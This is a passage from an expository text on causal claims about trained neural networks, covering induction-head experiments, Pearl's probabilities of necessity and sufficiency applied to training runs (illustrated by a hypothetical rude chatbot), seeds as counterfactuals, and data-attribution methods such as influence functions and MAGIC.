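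The component also affected how the rest of the network learned. When Godey and Artzi stopped its learning signal from reaching the other layers, most of its overall benefit disappeared. Adding the component therefore changes more than one thing, and the improvement in copying may not come only from the extra route for copying tokens.

### When a mechanism's usual signs mislead

The opposite approach is to encourage a mechanism and see whether the behaviour improves. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by adding copying exercises to ordinary training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in either the same or reverse order. At the start of training, an exercise came before about half of the ordinary passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

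One experiment compared models trained on ordinary text alone with models also trained on forward exercises, reversed exercises or a mixture of the two. The models had 0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion weights. Models of the same size had the same number of updates, and the results are averages over three seeds. At the two smaller sizes, the models trained with exercises had induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more heads with signs of induction, but they were no better at learning from examples in a prompt. At the largest size, the model trained on ordinary text alone had 12 heads with signs of induction, compared with at most 6 in the others, and it did best on a set of 19 simple tasks such as capitalising words.

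Sabry and Belz then disabled the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the strongest signs of induction. This lowered the ordinary models' scores on the 19 tasks by 22.6 per cent at the smallest size, 14.6 per cent at the middle size and 19.5 per cent at the largest, more than in any of the models trained with exercises. They conclude that ordinary training makes a model depend more on its top induction heads, while the exercises produce more redundant ones.

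As a control, they also disabled the same number of random heads. Subtracting that effect gives the extra loss from disabling induction heads, in percentage points:

| Weights | Ordinary text | Forward exercises | Reversed exercises | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 39.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.5 billion | 10.4 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 billion | 15.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 4.7 |

After this correction, the ordinary model no longer has the largest loss at the middle size. The figure of 39.6 is also doubtful, because disabling random heads raised that model's score by 17 per cent, which suggests a lot of noise. At the largest size, the ordinary model had both the stronger signs and the larger loss. The evidence that the exercises made models depend less on their induction heads is therefore mixed.

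The experiment better supports the simpler conclusion that strengthening the signs of a mechanism need not improve the behaviour. However, the exercises replaced some ordinary text, and all the models trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have cancelled out a benefit from the extra induction heads.

### Choosing the grain

The level of detail in a description is its *grain*. Whether two networks have "the same property" or "the same mechanism" depends on it, as the research on modular addition shows:

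| What we compare | Equal attention | Learned attention | The same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| How little the correct answer's score depends on distance (one example of each) | 0.17 | 0.85 | No |
| Shape of the inputs to a group of neurons | Mostly discs | Mostly discs | Nearly |
| Individual weights | One set of numbers | Another set | No |

Bechtel and Mundale's objection applies here. The networks have one property and two mechanisms if we describe their behaviour coarsely, by accuracy, and their mechanisms finely, by their weights. But their behaviour also differs when we describe it in more detail, and their mechanisms are nearly the same when we describe them more abstractly.

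If we can calculate a coarse description of a network from a detailed one, then networks that match on the detailed description also match on the coarse one. For example, two networks whose scores agree on every possible answer must have the same accuracy. The reverse doesn't hold, so equal accuracy can't show that the scores agree.

The right level of detail depends on the purpose. Biderman and colleagues compare the choice to asking whether we inherit eye colour or the genes that control the proteins behind it. If the cow team only wants to know whether its classifier will fail on beaches, the grass gap is enough. To know whether removing colour from the photographs will prevent the failure, the team has to distinguish networks that detect colour from those that detect texture.

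The team should choose the level of detail at which it compares networks before it sees the results. Almost any two networks match at some level of detail and differ at another, so a team that chooses afterwards could report either that the property survived or that it changed. The cow team could decide in advance that the property has survived if the grass gap is within 5 points of its original value on both colour and grey photographs. It could also retrain the original setup with several seeds first, to learn how much the mechanism varies when nothing else changes.

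A threshold can separate heads that hardly differ. In He and colleagues' study, a head that carried the answer on 91 per cent of prompts would count as sufficient and one at 89 per cent would not, so it is better to report the percentages as well as the number of heads. Small samples make the problem worse. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts, they wrongly accepted 38 per cent of claims that missed the threshold by half a percentage point.

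They also showed that researchers can specify such claims before testing them. For seven larger language models, they recorded claims such as "at most two heads are enough", along with the threshold, the sets of heads to test and the number of tests they expected to need. They then confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using a method that limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5 per cent.

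## From a comparison across runs to a claim about one model

He and colleagues could check each claim directly on the model it was about. Most retraining experiments produce rates across many runs, but people who want an explanation often have a single model in mind. Suppose a company's chatbot is rude to customers, and the company suspects that angry forum posts in the training data are the cause. An experiment may show that such posts usually make chatbots ruder, but the company wants to know whether they made this one rude.

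The general claim that F tends to produce P across runs doesn't imply the single-case claim that this model has P because of F, or vice versa. Training on forum posts could make most chatbots ruder even if one particular rude chatbot would have been rude without them. A factor that rarely produces a property can also be the reason one model has it. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl gives the example of someone who shoots at a person from 1,000 metres away. Such shots rarely hit, but if this one hit and killed the person, it caused the death.

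### Three probabilities

Pearl's paper defines three quantities that connect the two kinds of claim. Let Y₁ be 1 if a run would produce a model with the property when the factor is present, and 0 otherwise. Let Y₀ be the same for that run when the factor is absent. Every run has both values, but training it once reveals only one of them.

- The *probability of necessity*, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | factor and property both present), is the chance that the property would have been absent without the factor.
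- The *probability of sufficiency*, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | factor and property both absent), is the chance that adding the factor would have produced the property.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0), is the chance that a run has the property with the factor and lacks it without.

The company is asking whether the forum posts were necessary for the rudeness, because its chatbot was trained on them and is rude. A company with a polite chatbot trained without forum posts, wondering whether to add some, should ask whether they would be sufficient to make it rude.

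Let p₁ be the rate of the property with the factor and p₀ the rate without it. If the team assigns the factor at random, then

PN = PNS / p₁ and PS = PNS / (1 − p₀).

The experiment provides p₁ and p₀, but PNS depends on how the same run would turn out both ways. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a later paper with the same main title, show that the two rates confine it to a range:

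max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The upper limit holds because a run that depends on the factor must have the property with the factor and lack it without the factor, so such runs can't be more common than either outcome. The lower limit holds because at most a share p₀ of runs can have the property both with and without the factor, so at least p₁ − p₀ must have it only with the factor.

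Say the team trains 40 chatbots, and 18 of the 20 with forum posts are rude, compared with 6 of the 20 without. Then p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.3:

| | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.9 − 0.3, up to 1 − 0.3 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Necessity | Divide by 0.9 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | Divide by 0.7 | 0.86 to 1 |

If the company's chatbot is like the ones in the experiment, there is at least a two-thirds chance that it would have been polite without the posts. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the rate of a harm, and here the posts triple it. Tian and Pearl show that the courts' rule is a cautious version of "more probable than not", because PN must exceed 0.5 when the rate more than doubles.

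These ranges treat the two rates as exact. With only 20 runs per arm, the true rates could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent with the posts and from 12 to 54 per cent without them. That uncertainty is much wider than the ranges in the table, so the team would learn more from extra runs than from a better formula.

Necessity and sufficiency can differ greatly when a property is rare. Pearl analyses leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, where 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout from nuclear tests died, compared with 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If radiation never prevented a death and the groups did not otherwise differ, the chance that an exposed child who died would have survived without the exposure is 37.5 per cent. But the chance that exposure would have killed an unexposed child who survived is about 1.6 in 10,000. Similarly, a kind of document could be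 the likely reason one model has a strange habit and still be very unlikely to give another model that habit.

### Running every seed both ways

Now suppose the 40 runs came from 20 seeds, each of which the team trained once with the posts and once without. The totals of 18 and 6 leave three possibilities:

| | No reversed seeds | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude only with the posts | 12 | 13 | 14 |
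| Rude both ways | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Polite both ways | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rude only without the posts (reversed) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Necessity | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |

The paired results show which column is right, so the team no longer needs a range for these 20 seeds. Tian and Pearl's remark that the joint event behind PNS "can never be observed" is true of patients, but a team can train a network again from the same seed. If the company recorded its chatbot's seed, it could retrain from that seed without the posts and see whether the new chatbot is polite.

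A team without paired runs can still narrow the range by assuming that the factor never prevents the property. This assumption, called *monotonicity*, rules out reversed seeds and gives the first column. It can be wrong, as when removing some of the bad career advice made a model more misaligned.

Another way is to use what the team knows about each run. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) divides the cases into groups, calculates the limits within each group and combines them. Suppose half the runs in each arm used small batches and half used large ones. Among the small-batch runs, all 10 with the posts were rude, and so were 6 of the 10 without them. Among the large-batch runs, 8 of the 10 with the posts were rude, and none of those without them were. The lower and upper limits are then equal, at 0.4 for small batches and 0.8 for large ones, and the average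 is 0.6. Neither group can contain reversed cases, because no small-batch run with the posts was polite and no large-batch run without them was rude.

The formulas above apply to a factor that is either present or absent and a property that either appears or doesn't. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves the tightest possible limits for factors and outcomes with more than two values, such as several amounts of forum posts and several degrees of rudeness.

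The formulas also assume that the model being explained resembles the runs in the experiment. Pearl shows why this matters with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients assigned to the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 patients assigned to go without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. At the experiment's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The people who avoided it already account for all 28 deaths, so the two who took it and died would have lived without it. Their probability of necessity is therefore 1, though the experimental data alone show only that it is at least 0.125. Like these patients, developers choose for reasons, so a released model may differ from an experimenter's runs in ways that change the answer.

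### Whether a shared seed makes it the same network

A factor can have an average effect of zero and still decide every case. Pearl's example is a bet on a fair coin. Heads and tails each win half the time, so an experiment would show that the choice has no average effect. But everyone who wins would have lost by betting the other way. Likewise, if half the chatbots in each arm were rude, the probability of necessity (PN) could be anything from 0 to 1.

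*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places this problem on Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. The first rung covers what occurs together, the second what happens on average after a change, and the third what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on the next. The paper's examples concern components and prompts in finished models. Disabling a component may change a model's answers on average, but to call the component necessary for one answer, researchers also need a causal model that specifies what stays fixed when the component is disabled. A claim that one chatbot is rude because of forum posts also needs an assumption about what stays fixed, and pairing runs by seed is one way to supply it.

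One view is that a shared seed gives the same network under different training. Pearl says that a counterfactual claim can be tested directly if the background influences stay the same until the test. They rarely do with a coin toss, but in training they are mainly the initial weights and the order of the data, and a team can restore both.

The opposite view is that a shared seed guarantees very little. Deleting the forum posts can change the order of the remaining documents, leaving the two networks with only their initial weights in common. Replacing the posts with blanks, as Dai and Gifford did with pictures, keeps the other documents in place, but training can still magnify small differences. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of training data backwards through a run of 30,518 steps, and the quantity they were calculating grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent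 at each step, enough to double it every 140 to 175 steps. Two networks that begin with the same weights could therefore end up about as different as two that don't.

If the chips round numbers slightly differently on each training run, the seed determines only how likely the chatbot is to be rude. Pearl shows that the probability of necessity (PN) has no unique value in that case.

A shared seed defines a counterfactual only together with a rule for everything else, such as whether other text or blank space replaces the missing posts. Two reasonable rules could give different results for the same seed. The team can test how much this matters by retraining with small, irrelevant changes. For example, it could train ten chatbots with the posts and ten without, all from the company's seed, swapping a few unrelated documents each time. If all ten chatbots with the posts are rude and the other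 ten are polite, the claim about the company's own chatbot is fairly safe. If six are rude with the posts and one without, the original rudeness was partly luck, and the company can only give a probability for chatbots much like its own.

### Matches and oxygen

Even a correct claim of necessity can be a poor explanation. In Pearl (2019), *Sufficient Causes*, a fire starts exactly when somebody strikes a match and the room contains oxygen. After a fire, the probability of necessity is 1 for both, but most people would blame the match. Pearl suggests that they are responding to sufficiency:

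PS(match) ≈ P(oxygen) and PS(oxygen) ≈ P(match).

An ordinary room nearly always contains oxygen, so striking a match there has a probability of sufficiency close to 1. Adding oxygen to a room that lacks it almost never causes a fire, because people seldom strike matches there.

For the cow classifier, long enough training is like oxygen for a fire, necessary but almost always present. Suppose a network relies on grass exactly when its cow photographs show grass and its training lasts long enough. Suppose 99 per cent of setups train for long enough, 5 per cent have such photographs, and the two are unrelated. If a network relies on grass, both conditions were necessary. But the photographs are the better explanation, because their probability of sufficiency is 0.99, compared with 0.05 for the length of training.

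This ranking depends on the range of setups, as with Mackie's causal field, and would reverse if long training were the rarer condition. Pearl makes a similar point about chemistry, where fire is a reaction with oxygen and the match only provides some heat.

Sufficiency also depends on which conditions occur together. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a room has both a lit match and oxygen or neither. An experimenter who strikes a match in every room will start a fire half the time. But the rooms that would otherwise have had no lit match also have no oxygen, so striking a match there never starts a fire, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0. Likewise, a training factor could produce a property in half of an experimenter's setups but in none of the setups that developers currently train without it.

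Sufficiency alone isn't enough for a good explanation either, as the long-distance shot shows. A shot from that distance is unlikely to kill, but the death can't be explained without it. Even together, the two probabilities don't cover every case. Each of the three redundant bridge documents has a probability of necessity near zero, although the model learned the year from them as a group.

### Two questions about one training example

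Researchers in *data attribution* try to find out which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues point out that they often confuse two questions:

1. If we removed this example, reshuffled the rest and trained again, how much would the behaviour change on average?
2. How much does the behaviour of this model, from the run that actually took place, depend on this example?

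The answers differ partly because data used later in training has more influence on the result. Suppose a document raises the chance of a rude answer by 10 percentage points if it comes in the last tenth of training, and by 2 points if it comes earlier. Its average effect over random orders is 2.8 points. But if it came in the last tenth of the company's run, it raised that chatbot's chance of a rude answer by 10 points. Someone deciding whether to include the document in future training needs the average, while someone investigating this chatbot needs the effect in the company's run.

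Ilyas and Engstrom show what an average misses by dividing the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − mean outcome)² + variance between runs.

A better method that predicts from the data alone can reduce the first part but not the second. The error in predicting effects divides the same way. In the cow experiment, predicting the mean effect of 25 points for every seed makes the first part zero but still leaves a typical error of about 13 points. Fixing the initial weights and data order removes the variance between runs, which makes an exact answer possible for each network. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging such answers over many seeds also answers the first question. The reverse doesn't work, because nobody can recover the five separate effects from their mean.

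### Estimates made without retraining

Retraining once for every example would be far too expensive for a language model, so researchers often use *influence functions*. These estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly less, then extrapolate to removing it completely. The classic formula for the influence of a training example z on a test example z′ is

influence = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

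Each g is a gradient, which describes how the loss on that example changes as the weights change. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. The formula first estimates how far the weights would move if z counted less in training, then how much that movement would change the loss on z′.

Extrapolation can go badly wrong when examples are redundant. In the bridge example, the slope of the probability curve at three documents predicts a fall of 0.018 points if one document is removed and about 0.05 if all three are. Removing one actually lowers the probability by 0.24 points, and removing all three lowers it by 88.

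The classic formula uses only the final weights, so it doesn't account for when an example appeared in training. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, traces an example's effect through each recorded update, which makes it suitable for the second question. Lee and colleagues tested it in November 2026 on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half the training text came from the web, and the other half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and computer code. The models practised multiplying and then adding, and were tested on problems with the order reversed.

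To check the estimates, Lee and colleagues removed sets of text blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. For periods of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a full run of the smaller model, the numbers became too large for the computer to handle. Limiting their growth fixed that, but the correlations were only about 0.2. The method was therefore much better at estimating the effect of a model's last 100 training steps than the effect of its whole training.

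The rankings of individual blocks were specific to a run. When the researchers changed the seed, the batch size or the learning rule, the new block rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old ones. A block that mattered a great deal to one network could therefore hardly matter to another. The patterns for whole formats held across runs. Worked examples and isolated facts were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of blocks as in the training data overall.

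Lee and colleagues also removed one arithmetic format at a time, starting when the larger model had just begun to solve the test problems. The control removed the same number of blocks at random, and each condition had three seeds:

| Removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

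This is good evidence for a general claim about worked examples in this setup, even though the ranking of any one block would not transfer to another run. However, the test problems used the same layout as the worked examples, so the models may have needed the examples partly to learn the layout.

Classic influence functions had more mixed results in another evaluation, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They then selected test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked whether the influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

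Up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction that distinguishes "There are few cars" from "There are all cars". For words such as "himself" in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 per cent, whereas an ordinary keyword search reached 100 per cent. For facts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France.

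A low figure doesn't prove the estimates were wrong. Reading "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn when to use "himself", even though it lacks the construction. Sindlinger and colleagues mention separate work in which removing highly ranked sentences of this kind lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The rankings could be tested directly by removing the top-ranked sentences for each question and retraining the model.

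In the experiment on facts, the average also hides many differences on individual facts. Of 601 facts with enough support in one training set, the full model got 18.8 per cent right and the filtered model 15.1 per cent, a net loss of about 22 facts. From those two rates alone, the share that only the full model got right could be anywhere from 3.7 to 18.8 per cent. Comparing the results fact by fact shows that it was 8.7 per cent, or 52 facts, so there must be about 30 others that only the filtered model got right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the filtering removed competing answers, so that without "Warsaw", for example, the model could answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also have contributed, because the two models had the same initial weights but read their data in different orders, and the experiment used only one seed.

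### Crediting a stage of training

A company may care less about single documents than about whether a fault came from pre-training or from a later round of fine-tuning. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage S on one particular model as

effect of S = performance after all updates − performance after all updates except those in S.

In the second term, the later updates still happen but start from different weights. To avoid retraining, the researchers estimate how each skipped update would have changed the weights, carry that change forward through the remaining steps, and add up the results.

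They compared these estimates with actual retraining. For networks that read handwritten digits, the average correlation was 0.95. It varied more on three other tasks, each with three stages of training:

| Task | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting abusive comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

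Zhang, Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of steps left when the stage begins. The estimates should therefore be least accurate for early stages. The results for the photographs fit this, but for the X-rays the last stage had the lowest correlation between estimated and true effects. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were always half the true effect would correlate perfectly with it.

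Skipping a training stage also changes two things at once, because it removes both the stage's documents and its weight updates. Replacing it with an equally long stage on other text would help separate their effects.

An early stage can also matter because it prepares the model to learn from a later one. Lee and colleagues pre-trained one small model on computer code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pre-trained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Yet removing the code examples from the arithmetic stage did no more harm than removing random blocks. A researcher who looked only at the arithmetic stage would have concluded that code hardly mattered and missed most of the difference between the two models.
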